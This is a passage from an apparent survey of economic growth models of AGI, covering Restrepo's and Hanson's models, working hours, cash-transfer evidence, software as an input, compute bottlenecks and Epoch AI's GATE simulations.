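*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the last reason on the list to reply directly to Restrepo. It argues that people will be missed because somebody has to direct AI agents, check their work and accept liability for it. Without such checks, more agents would produce more work that looks useful but damages the economy. In Restrepo's terms, verification is therefore a bottleneck with an infinite replacement cost. The argument fails if AI systems can check one another reliably.

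The economist Alex Imas is more optimistic about demand. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas predicts that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on a "relational sector" where the human provider is part of the value, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality. Labor's share of income may fall, but not to zero. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which attributes more than 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. The richest fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

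Lashkari and coauthors make a related objection in their commentary on Restrepo's paper. Restrepo's production function covers both how the economy makes goods and how much people value them, and constant returns imply that people buy the same mix of goods however rich they get. If demand shifts as people get richer, human services could become more important than the model allows. But such shifts would support Hanson's result only if spending on people kept pace with output through many doublings.

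Existing evidence shows that buyers care who made something, but not how much more they would pay if they were a hundred times richer. In an experiment that Imas describes, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of prints made by people and 21% to the value of those made by AI. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* describes a supposed Picasso that sold for $2 million and lost its appeal when it turned out to be a forgery, although it was a perfect visual copy.

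Trammell and Korinek note that motor vehicles replaced horses in most work, yet total spending on horses has not approached zero. They conclude that economic theory can't predict the future prices of services provided by people. Even if spending on horses stayed constant, it would be a shrinking share of a growing economy, which is closer to Restrepo's prediction than to Hanson's.

### Science with a given supply of compute

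Without automated research, Restrepo's economy grows at the same rate as compute. The paper also lets AGI do scientific work, with technology following the semi-endogenous equation. Growth then settles at:

g = (1 + 1/β) × (growth of compute)

In this formula, Restrepo uses β for how fast ideas get harder to find, not for capital's share of output, so it corresponds to d in the earlier research equation. Because researchers in his model don't make one another less productive, 1/β equals r, the returns to research. Compute therefore counts once in production and again, with weight r, through better technology.

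With r at one third and compute growing by 20% a year, output grows by 27%. An economy that used all its compute for production would grow by 20%, and one that used all of it for research would grow by less than 7%. Restrepo also derives the best long-run division of compute, which gives 23% to research if people's impatience is 2% a year and η, their preference for even consumption, is 1. The fraction should be higher at first if technology lags behind the available compute.

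Restrepo concludes that automated science need not cause a growth explosion, because that would require an explosion of compute. This rules out accelerating growth, but not explosive growth of more than 30% a year. If r is one third, output grows that fast when compute grows by more than 22.5% a year. If compute kept doubling every seven months after machines took over all bottlenecks, output would grow almost fivefold each year.

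### Compute bought with output

The steady growth rate in Restrepo's model depends on compute growing at a rate set outside the model. In reality, companies buy chips and data centers with part of what the economy produces. If they invest a fixed fraction of output and a unit of compute has a constant price, the same production and research equations give:

Growth of compute ∝ A

Growth of A ∝ Q / A^β

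Once labor hardly matters, output is proportional to technology (A) times compute (Q), so investment per unit of existing compute is proportional to A. Better technology therefore makes compute grow faster, and more compute improves technology. Growth accelerates for any positive r, as in the earlier models where machines do all research and production.

In both economies in the next table, compute starts out growing by 20% a year and technology improving by 6.7%. The returns to research are one third, the split of compute between production and research is fixed, and nothing wears out. The growth rates are instantaneous, like Hanson's 45%.

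| Years | Growth of output, compute grows at a given rate | Growth of output, compute bought with output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 27% | 36% |
| 10 | 27% | 56% |
| 15 | 27% | 129% |
| 19 | 27% | output becomes infinite |

Firms in Hanson's basic model also buy computers with output, but diminishing returns keep growth steady. Restrepo assumes constant returns, which remove that limit. Thompson and colleagues object to this assumption because scarce materials such as rare earth minerals may limit growth whatever AI can do. As with land, a fixed input that accounts for a small share of output would weaken the feedback loop but probably not stop it.

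They also criticize the premise that compute keeps growing on its own. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. AI chips have done better recently, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, most of the growth in the hardware used to train language models came from buying more of it, since a dollar bought only 45 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2014.

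This makes it hard to defend taking the growth rate of compute as given in the long run. Spending on chips can grow faster than output for a while, but eventually it can grow only as fast as output. If chips also stopped getting cheaper, the growth of compute would depend entirely on output and technology, as in the equations above. Slower progress in hardware would therefore delay acceleration but not prevent it.

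The delay could be long. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision which found that people will remain cheaper than machines for decades in tasks that machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. Ten halvings cut a cost about a thousandfold, so this can apply only to tasks that now cost thousands of times more to automate than to pay a person to do. If many bottleneck tasks were this expensive to automate, investors would have little reason to buy the compute that the economy in Restrepo's model needs, and the supply of compute might stop growing before machines took over the remaining work.

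## Working hours that people choose

Most growth models fix the number of hours that people work. Korinek and colleagues, for example, take labor supply as given in all three of Anthropic's scenarios. But people may work less as they get richer, or as machines push wages down. If they do, the effect on growth depends on how much production still relies on human work.

### Hanson's choice of hours

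In a variation on the basic model, Hanson lets people choose the fraction of their time, l, that they spend working. A person receives a fraction ε (epsilon) of the economy's output from owning capital and machine workers, and also earns wages of w × l, where w is the pay for working all the time. The person cares about consumption, leisure and work itself:

Utility = (εY + w × l)^ξ × l^κ × (1 − l)^ζ

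The exponents ξ (xi), κ (kappa) and ζ (zeta) measure the importance of consumption, the fulfillment of working, and leisure. Utility is highest when a little more work brings no further gain:

ξ × w/(εY + w × l) + κ/l = ζ/(1 − l)

The left side is the benefit of more work, in consumption and in fulfillment. The right side is the cost in lost leisure. If s is the share of the person's income that comes from wages, this rearranges to:

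l = (ξs + κ) / (ξs + κ + ζ)

Hours therefore depend on the source of income, not its level. If wages and ownership income both double, s and hours stay the same. This is the situation before machine workers exist, when wages keep pace with output. (If the population is growing, each person's fraction ε also has to shrink, or ownership income would outpace wages.) Once wages are negligible, s is zero, and the working fraction settles at κ/(κ + ζ).

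The next table uses the illustrative weights ξ = 1, κ = 0.2 and ζ = 1, and assumes 112 waking hours in a week.

| Full-time wage compared with ownership income | Share of income from wages | Fraction of time worked | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ownership income | 100% | 55% | 61 |
| 5 times | 70% | 47% | 53 |
| Equal | 23% | 30% | 34 |
| One tenth | 2% | 18% | 20 |
| Negligible wage | 0% | 17% | 19 |

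In Hanson's economy, people earn a quarter of output by working. If they also own everything else, the average person works 31% of the time, close to the third row. After machines take over, wages fall by 35% a year and ownership income per person grows by 43.5% a year. Someone who starts in the third row works 23% of the time after one year and 19% after two, so most of the adjustment happens quickly.

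People who own nothing would keep working 55% of the time even as their pay collapses, because wages are their only income. In this model, people work less because they have other income, and falling wages alone don't reduce their hours.

### Why hours have fallen

Under the preferences Hanson assumes, hours stay constant in ordinary times, but actual hours have fallen. Boppart and Krusell's *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2016) finds that hours per person fell by a little under 0.5% a year across 25 countries between 1870 and 1998. At that rate, hours halve in about 150 years.

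Higher pay affects hours in two ways. An hour of leisure costs more in lost wages, which encourages work, but people are also richer and can afford more leisure. In Hanson's formula, the two effects cancel when all income grows in proportion. Boppart and Krusell look for preferences in which the second effect is slightly stronger and hours fall at a steady rate. They prove that utility must then depend on:

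C × v(h × C^(ν/(1 − ν)))

C is consumption, h is hours and v is a decreasing function. When ν (nu) is positive, working the same hours becomes more of a burden as people get richer. On a steady path, each 1% rise in productivity lowers hours by ν percent and raises consumption by 1 − ν percent. Productivity growth of 2% and a 0.4% fall in hours imply a ν of about 0.2.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the burden of an extra hour is proportional to the hours already worked, and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/C^η. People then work until h is proportional to w/C^η. If consumption is proportional to wages times hours, this gives:

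h ∝ w^(−(η − 1)/(η + 1))

Hours are constant when η is 1, but when η is 1.5 the exponent is −0.2, which matches the historical decline in hours. *Endogenous working hours, overlapping generations, and balanced neoclassical growth* (Irmen, 2025) shows that steady growth with falling hours is also possible when technology is endogenous.

Under these preferences, hours can keep falling toward zero, because people get no satisfaction from work itself. If machines took over all work in Hanson's model, wages would fall while consumption rose, and hours would eventually drop by about 63% a year. So whether people would still work in such an economy depends on whether they value work for its own sake, and we can't tell that from the historical decline in hours.

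Researchers disagree about how much of that decline reflects preferences. Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025), in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, find that annual hours per worker worldwide have fallen from about 3,200 to 2,100 since 1800, while hourly productivity has risen 24-fold. They estimate that hours fall by 0.15% for each 1% rise in productivity, but call this a "political" elasticity because most of the decline occurred between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were gaining power.

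They also write that people took 35–40% of the rise in productivity as leisure, so output per person rose to only 15 times its original level, instead of the 24 times it would have reached at constant hours. Leisure reduced the growth rate, which matters more here, by just 15%.

Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, argue that development does not by itself shorten working hours. Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, worked about 30 hours a week on average in 1900 and work about the same today. Men work less than they did, but more women have paid jobs. Hours have fallen among the young and the old, which Gethin and Saez attribute to schooling and public pensions.

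Boppart and Krusell also find no downward trend in total US hours since the Second World War, and treat the US as an exception. Hours per US worker kept falling, by about 0.2% a year from 1970 to 2015, but more people took jobs. Women's employment can't rise forever, so total hours could start to fall again. A decline of 0.4% a year is a reasonable assumption for a long-run model, but probably too fast for the United States in recent decades.

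### The effect on growth

In Hanson's formulas, a 0.4% yearly decline in hours has the same effect as slower population growth. The supply of human labor grows by 1.1% a year instead of 1.5%. With technology that improves at a fixed rate, growth before automation becomes:

g = (1% + 0.25 × 1.1% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / 0.48 = 4.1%

With learning by doing, each percentage point of growth in human labor adds almost three points to output growth, compared with about half a point when technology improves at a fixed rate.

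| Model | Growth, constant hours | Growth, hours fall 0.4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed technology, before automation | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Learning by doing, before automation | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Learning by doing, human share of 0.241 | 64% | 47% |
| Fixed technology, human-only services with a share of 0.05 | 31% | 31% |
| Fixed technology, machines do all work | 45% | 45% |

With Hanson's rounded learning rates, the figure in the second row falls to 3.1%. In the last row, hours have no effect because the human share is zero. If people work less, investors build more machine workers.

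The threshold for accelerating growth with learning by doing stays at a human share of about 0.24, because hours appear only in the numerator of that formula. The 13% threshold in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also stays the same, because it depends on the strength of the feedback and not on how fast human effort grows. In semi-endogenous models, shorter hours for researchers slow technological growth until machines take over the research. The slowdown is r times the rate at which hours decline, or 0.13 percentage points a year if r is one third.

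A fixed decline of 0.4% is an approximation, because in Boppart and Krusell's theory hours fall faster when wages rise faster. The approximation makes little difference before automation. With ν at 0.2, growth would be 4.0% with fixed technology and 3.1% with learning by doing.

The choice of working hours matters more if people still provide some services. In Hanson's example with a human share of 0.05, wages grow by about 30% a year. Hours would then fall by 7% a year, halving every decade, and growth would drop from 31.1% to 29.8%, just below the threshold for explosive growth. Most human working time could disappear with little effect on growth, as long as buyers kept spending 5% of output on the remaining human services.

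### Hours when people are the weak link

In every model with competitive wages, a 1% cut in hours initially lowers output by 1% times labor's share of income. In the economy Restrepo describes, that share shrinks toward zero as compute grows, so working time has little effect on output. When tasks can't easily replace one another, labor's share can instead rise as machines improve.

The two-task example from the start of the report, in which people do one task and machines do the other, shows the difference. The next table shows how much output falls when people work 10% fewer hours.

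| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | Both tasks equal | Machine task 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |

At σ = 0.5, output falls by almost the same proportion as hours, because human work has become the bottleneck. Falling hours also slow growth. If machines do everything else nearly without limit, output per person can grow only as fast as people's productivity times their hours. At ν = 0.2, people take a fifth of their productivity gains as leisure. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, so if they always do some of the tasks, output per person would eventually grow by about 0.4% a year instead of 0.5%.

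But people might not choose to work less in such an economy. In the example with σ = 0.5, the human task's share of income rises from 50% to 99%. If everyone owned an equal part of the machines, the working fraction would rise from 41% to 54% under Hanson's formula with the earlier weights, because human work limits output. The fraction would fall if machines could replace that work.

Labor's share can still fall for a time in a weak-link economy if machines take over tasks quickly. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it drops from 60% to 45% by 2030. With equal ownership and the same weights, hours would fall by about 11% and output by roughly 5%, about a fifth of the gain from AI in that scenario. Capital ownership is far from equal, so both declines would probably be smaller.

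### What people do with unearned income

Cash trials and lotteries offer evidence on these choices. The most detailed US trial gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their labor force participation was 3.9 percentage points lower. They used the extra time mainly for leisure. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount, and each dollar of cash lowered the household's other income by about 29 cents.

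*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) finds a stronger response among lottery winners, whose household earnings fall by about 50 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income. With the weights in the table above, Hanson's formula gives a drop of 38 cents for the first dollar received by someone who lives entirely on wages, so the example is realistic for small changes in income.

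Other trials give mixed results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) collects 30 randomized US trials that report employment. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across all 30. In the four largest, which had more than half of all recipients, it fell by an average of 3.2 points, or 0.18% for each 1% of extra income. The large trials deserve more weight because half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer. Trials that reported dropout also lost an average of 37% of their participants.

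Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews over 40 programs and reaches the opposite conclusion, because full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of them. This evidence is weaker because the organization campaigns for such payments, its review includes programs without random assignment, and counting programs gives a small trial as much weight as a large one.

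In Germany, people who received €1,200 a month for three years were as likely to have a job as the control group, according to *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025). They kept working 40 hours a week on average, the German broadcaster DW reported. A small shift to part-time work was not statistically significant. The trial had only 122 recipients, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, so it could easily have missed a reduction of an hour or two a week.

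The size of these responses is also evidence about why hours fell historically. If preferences explain the decline, each 1% of extra income must reduce work by more than 0.2%, because the reduction has to outweigh the incentive to work more when pay rises. The response of lottery winners is large enough. The 0.18% in the largest cash trials is slightly too small, which fits better with the view that laws and pensions caused much of the decline. But the trials measured employment rather than hours, and people may be reluctant to quit a job over payments that will soon end.

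Full automation would change incomes far more than any of these studies did. The US trial raised household income by about 40% for three years and left wages as they were. In Hanson's model, wages permanently become negligible compared with income from ownership.

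## Human capital, hardware and software as separate inputs

The earlier models in Hanson's paper count education and most software as general capital, along with factories and roads. The last model treats education and software as separate inputs. A person needs education to do a job, a computer needs software, and investors choose how much to spend on each. Hanson concludes that the earlier results are robust to this change. The growth equation keeps its form, but the growth rate depends on how fast software gets cheaper and on whether many machines can share it.

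### Two ways to do a job

Output depends on all jobs together, as in Hanson's model of jobs that pass to machines one by one:

ln Y = ln A + μ ln K + j × (average of ln f over all jobs)

K now covers only physical capital other than computers, with an output share of μ (mu). The combined output share of all jobs is j. In each job, the work comes from labor with human capital or from hardware with software:

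f = a × h^(1 − τ) × e^τ + m^(1 − τ) × s^τ

Here *h* is labor, *e* is human capital, *m* is hardware, *s* is software and *a* is people's advantage over computers in the job. The exponent *τ* (tau) is the weight of know-how (education or software) and differs between jobs. If *τ* is 0.5, four times as much education makes a worker twice as productive. A unit of education, software or other capital always costs the same, and only hardware gets cheaper.

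Hanson uses σ inconsistently for the weight in each job. In the production function, σ is the exponent on labor and hardware, but in the text and the definitions of the output shares, it is the weight of education and software. Writing τ for know-how, as above, removes the inconsistency without affecting the growth equation.

### A second error in the growth equation

In a competitive market, each input to a job earns a fixed fraction of output. Education and software have constant prices, so the amount of each in a given job grows as fast as output, at the rate g. Hardware grows at g − g_P, as before. Labor in each remaining human job grows at g_H minus the growth rate of α, since people crowd into fewer jobs as α falls. The movement of the border again adds nothing by itself. Adding up the inputs gives:

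g = g_A + β g + α (g_H − growth of α) + γ (g − g_P)

This rearranges to:

(1 − β − γ) g = g_A + α g_H − γ g_P − α × (growth of α)

This is the corrected equation from the earlier model of jobs. The share β now includes education and software as well as physical capital. β stays constant during the transition because education's share of a job becomes software's share when a machine takes over the job.

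Hanson's printed equation also subtracts 2 × j × (growth of a), where a is the human advantage in the border job. The 2 comes from an intermediate step in which the output of a human job is proportional to a². Substituting the amounts of labor and education that firms would choose makes output proportional to a instead. The term does not belong in the equation with either exponent, for the same reason as in the earlier model.

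The error is larger than in the model without know-how. Suppose education and software account for 0.2 of β's total of 0.5, and the human advantage triples between the job at 25% and the job at 75%, as before. When machines do half of all jobs, the corrected equation gives output growth of 23% a year, while the printed equation gives a decline of 6% a year.

The growth rates before and after the transition stay the same, and a single border still separates human jobs from machine jobs. The speed of the transition needs another correction. Know-how costs the same for people and machines, so people's whole advantage is reflected in the pay for raw labor. At the border, a worker earns a^(1/(1 − τ)) times as much as a computer. If τ is 0.5 in every job, a threefold difference in human advantage becomes a ninefold difference in relative pay, and the transition in Hanson's example takes almost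 six years instead of four.

### How much depends on the price of software

Growth after the transition is still 45% because Hanson assumes that hardware and software contribute to a machine's work in the same proportions as labor and education contribute to a person's work in the same job. Labor's output share of 0.25 therefore passes entirely to hardware, which gets cheaper every year.

But a machine may need much more software for a job than a person needs education. Suppose half of the 0.25 passes to software instead. The basic formula then becomes:

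g = (1% + 0.145 × 34.7% + 0.125 × yearly fall in software prices) / 0.23

If software prices don't fall, growth after automation is 26% a year, below the threshold for explosive growth. If they halve every year (a continuously compounded decline of 69% a year), growth is 64% a year.

| Part of labor's share that passes to software | Growth if software prices stay constant | Growth if they halve every two years | Growth if they halve every year |
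|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| A quarter | 36% | 45% | 54% |
| Half | 26% | 45% | 64% |
| Three quarters | 17% | 45% | 73% |
| All | 7% | 45% | 83% |

With an even split, growth exceeds 30% as long as software gets at least 7% cheaper each year. Hanson's result therefore holds if software gets cheaper about as fast as hardware, but not if most of a machine worker's cost is software that people have to write by hand.

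Hanson suggests representing cheaper software as a decline in the human advantage, a. This moves the border between human and machine jobs, but it does so by making people worse at their jobs, without making machines better. Once machines do every job, a no longer appears in the equations, so cheaper software would add nothing to growth. To represent better software correctly, the model would also need general technology to improve.

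Cheaper software would also push wages down faster. With τ at 0.5 and software prices halving every year, wages for raw labor would eventually fall by about 65% a year, compared with 29% if hardware alone got cheaper.

### Software that many machines can share

Hanson treats software like any other capital, so ten machines need ten times as much software as one. But once a company has paid to write a program, it can copy it at almost no cost. Economists call such a good non-rival, because one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A person's education is available only to that person, and each new worker has to learn the same skills from the start.

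Copying changes the production function. In Hanson's version, the work that machines do in a job can be written as m × (s/m)^τ, so it depends on software per machine. If every machine can run all the software written for the job, S, it becomes:

f = m × S^τ

With τ at 0.5, doubling the number of machines doubles the work done, whereas in Hanson's version it adds only 41% unless the amount of software also increases.

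In the example where half of labor's share passes to software at a constant price, hardware regains its full output share of 0.27 and software adds another 0.125. This shrinks the denominator from 0.23 to 0.105 and raises growth from 26% to 99% a year. Growth would accelerate without limit if software's share exceeded 0.23. This calculation assumes that each dollar spent on software improves it as much as the previous dollar did. If ideas get harder to find, software behaves like the technologies with their own returns to research, r, and a higher r makes acceleration more likely.

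Copies of an AI model still need computers to run on. *GATE* captures this by separating the computing used to train a model from the computing used to run it, called inference. A model needs to be trained only once, because any number of copies can use the result, but running it takes computing each time. A company with few chips therefore has few AI workers, however good its model is.

### Growiec's hardware-software framework

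Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, build a growth model on this connection between programs and machines. They argue that the usual division between capital and labor is in the wrong place. All production needs physical action, which they call hardware, and instructions for that action, which they call software. Muscles and machines both supply hardware, while brains and computer programs both supply software:

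Y = F(physical labor + physical capital, human thought + digital software)

Human thought is the number of workers multiplied by their average skill and the level of technology. Digital software is the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms and the same level of technology. Software grows with computing because a company can copy a program onto every available computer.

People and machines are substitutes within hardware and within software, but hardware and software are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and the two are equally important at the start, unlimited software would only double output, because the same machines still have to do the physical work.

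Treating hardware and software as separate inputs changes the growth predicted after full automation. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, technology multiplies all output, so research can make growth accelerate. Growiec and colleagues' framework instead has technology multiply only software. Once software is plentiful, output is proportional to hardware, so better software can no longer speed up growth.

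In the first section's example of an economy without human labor, growth rises from 5% to 15% and then to 35% as better technology doubles the output from each unit of capital twice. In this framework, with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited software can double that output only once, so growth rises no higher than 15%.

This limit is physical. Moving a load takes energy, and even computation requires a minimum amount, so hardware can't become more efficient forever. This is a good argument against infinite output but a weaker one against decades of acceleration, since present machines may be far from the limits. The framework also counts a machine that does twice the work as two units of capital. If such machines cost no more than the old ones, the economy accumulates hardware faster, and growth can rise well above the rate in the example until physical limits stop the improvement.

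Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect economic growth to rise toward the historical growth rate of general-purpose computing, which they put at 20–30% a year. That would be about ten times the present rate but not explosive. The figure comes from past trends, and the framework doesn't imply it. Computing grew that fast while it was a small part of the economy. Once it is a large part, its growth depends on the saving rate and the cost of building machines.

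Growth on this scale requires full automation. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2022) shows that automating some steps of a task raises demand for people in the remaining steps, while automating every step lowers demand for people. If one essential step still needs a person, human thought continues to limit growth. Growiec and Prettner include management and politics among these essential steps, so people would have to hand over major decisions to AI.

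Growiec and colleagues also apply the framework to US data for 1968–2019. Software grew faster than hardware, and human capital contributed most to growth, followed by digital software. These results support treating the inputs separately, but they can't confirm the forecast, which assumes that human thought and digital software will become substitutes. The estimates treat them as complements, as they have been so far. If they do become substitutes, labor's share of income would fall steeply toward zero, according to *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a short summary of the work.

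### Better software on the same chips

In Growiec's framework, better software eventually stops raising output if hardware doesn't grow. AI research could face the same problem, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, whether AI progress can accelerate depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate how easily computing can substitute for researchers in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have greatly increased the amount of computing per researcher.

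The economic model was tested in two versions. In one, research needs labor and computing. In the other, it needs labor and experiments close in size to the largest AI models, so each experiment takes more computing as those models grow.

| Data used | Elasticity, labor and computing | Elasticity, labor and large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Since 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
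| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing costs | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The two main estimates have opposite implications. If labor and computing are equally important at the start, a hundredfold increase in researchers on the same chips multiplies research effort by 35 at an elasticity of 2.58. At zero, it adds nothing. (A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

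Whitfill and Wu consider the results in each column qualitatively similar. However, computing becomes a bottleneck at values below one. The 0.89 estimate is in that range, and the estimate for the years since 2020 is too imprecise to rule that range out. The data cover only 27 company-years.

A more serious problem with the estimates near zero is that Whitfill and Wu assumed every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They lacked data on research computing and took this figure from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in the data. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the regression, which helps to explain why the equation fits almost perfectly. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of how companies would trade off researchers against experiments.

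Smaller experiments could relax the limit. If researchers learn to use experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many, but they get that gain only once. With fixed chips and an elasticity below one, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to sustain acceleration.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for experiments, for running virtual researchers and for training new models as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labor and data. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among these uses, so running more virtual researchers could leave fewer chips for testing their ideas.

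### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli leaves out experiments and asks only whether AI could supply enough research labor on a fixed number of chips. AI can improve in efficiency, which is how much research work a chip can do on tasks AI has already taken over, or in capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. A model that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient, not more capable.

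The next table shows total research effort under Tadepalli's formula, with a human workforce of 1 and an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks.

| AI labor compared with human labor | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

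If AI can do only half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labor raises research effort less than sixfold, because people still have to do the rest. If AI labor only equals human labor, making AI capable of more than half of the tasks adds nothing, because it just spreads the same chips over more work. So both of Tadepalli's conditions, on efficiency and on capability, have to hold.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. An AI model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of 96 test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Slightly less than half of the growth in time horizon comes from better software, and the rest comes from more computing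 power. If software kept improving at the same rate while the number of chips stayed fixed, people's share of research tasks would fall by about 69% a year.

That is more than 16 times the automation rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the computer industry. The higher estimate relies on well-defined tasks that testers can time and score, and it assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. Choosing a research direction may be hard for other reasons. Even so, the main estimate of the returns to capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of one for acceleration, with a plausible range of 0.60 to 8.22. The returns to efficiency are only slightly above one.

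Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs in Tadepalli's simulations. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of how much computing AI needs for a fixed task would therefore help predict acceleration more than further tests of which tasks AI can do. The model leaves out full automation and AI that surpasses the best human researchers, both of which could make acceleration more likely.

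### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* removes the assumption that the number of chips is fixed. Each year, a hypothetical planner divides the economy's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital in the way that is best for consumers in the long run.

Hardware and software follow separate semi-endogenous equations, each with an upper limit on improvement. Software improvements immediately make every existing chip more useful, whereas hardware improvements affect only new chips. If 30% of the chip stock wears out each year and spending stays constant, a doubling of hardware efficiency takes 2.3 years to deliver half its benefit.

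The cost of expanding chip production rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, whereas in Hanson's model production can expand instantly at a constant cost. With an exponent of 3 and a time parameter of one year, adding 10% to the stock of chips within a year costs 10% more per chip than a very slow expansion, and doubling the stock within a year costs 133% more.

Above a starting level, each tenfold increase in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better software) automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. Extra compute when a model is used can partly replace training compute. For example, a model given 100 times as much compute to work on a problem may perform like one trained with ten times as much. The number of AI workers on a task equals the compute assigned to it divided by the amount each worker needs.

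*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in its default simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. For growth to exceed 30% a year, AI must be able to do 50–70% of tasks. Growth is this fast even though the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, which means the tasks left to people limit output.

The next table shows why. It gives the largest possible increase in the economy's total labor input, relative to no automation, if AI labor is unlimited in the automated tasks. The last two columns use Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3.

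| Tasks automated | σ = 0.61, workers change tasks | σ = 0.61, workers can't | σ = 0.3, workers change tasks | σ = 0.3, workers can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times | 3.0 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 366 times | 37 times | 27 times | 2.7 times |

If labor input rises 2.5-fold over five years and capital grows at the same rate, output grows by 20% a year. Much of the growth before full automation is therefore a large one-time gain spread over a few years. The same gain spread over 30 years would add only about 3% a year, so the growth rate depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks.

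That speed depends on investment, where the model is furthest from reality. The best plan in the default simulation invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. This plan leads to 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They see the gap between simulated and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledge that investors may know of obstacles the model leaves out.

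Potlogea and Ho then add three frictions:

- Investors act as if research had only a tenth of its true effect, because others would receive most of the benefits.
- Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers can't move to another task when AI takes over theirs.

The first friction hardly changes AI investment in 2025. Adding the second lowers that investment from 24% to about 15% of world output. With all three frictions, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

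This test is weaker than it seems because two of the three frictions disappear as automation advances. Workers' inability to change tasks stops mattering when no task needs them, and investors' doubts end once AI passes 30%. The result supports the view that slow adjustment only delays explosive growth. But because the model assumes that full automation is always possible, it can't show what would happen if some tasks permanently needed people.

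GATE also leaves out forces that could make growth faster. Technology outside AI never improves, so AI speeds up growth only by adding workers and improving its own hardware and software. Software research has its own equation, but Potlogea and Ho find that the model can't produce an explosion in software alone. In the model, software efficiency can improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% a year.
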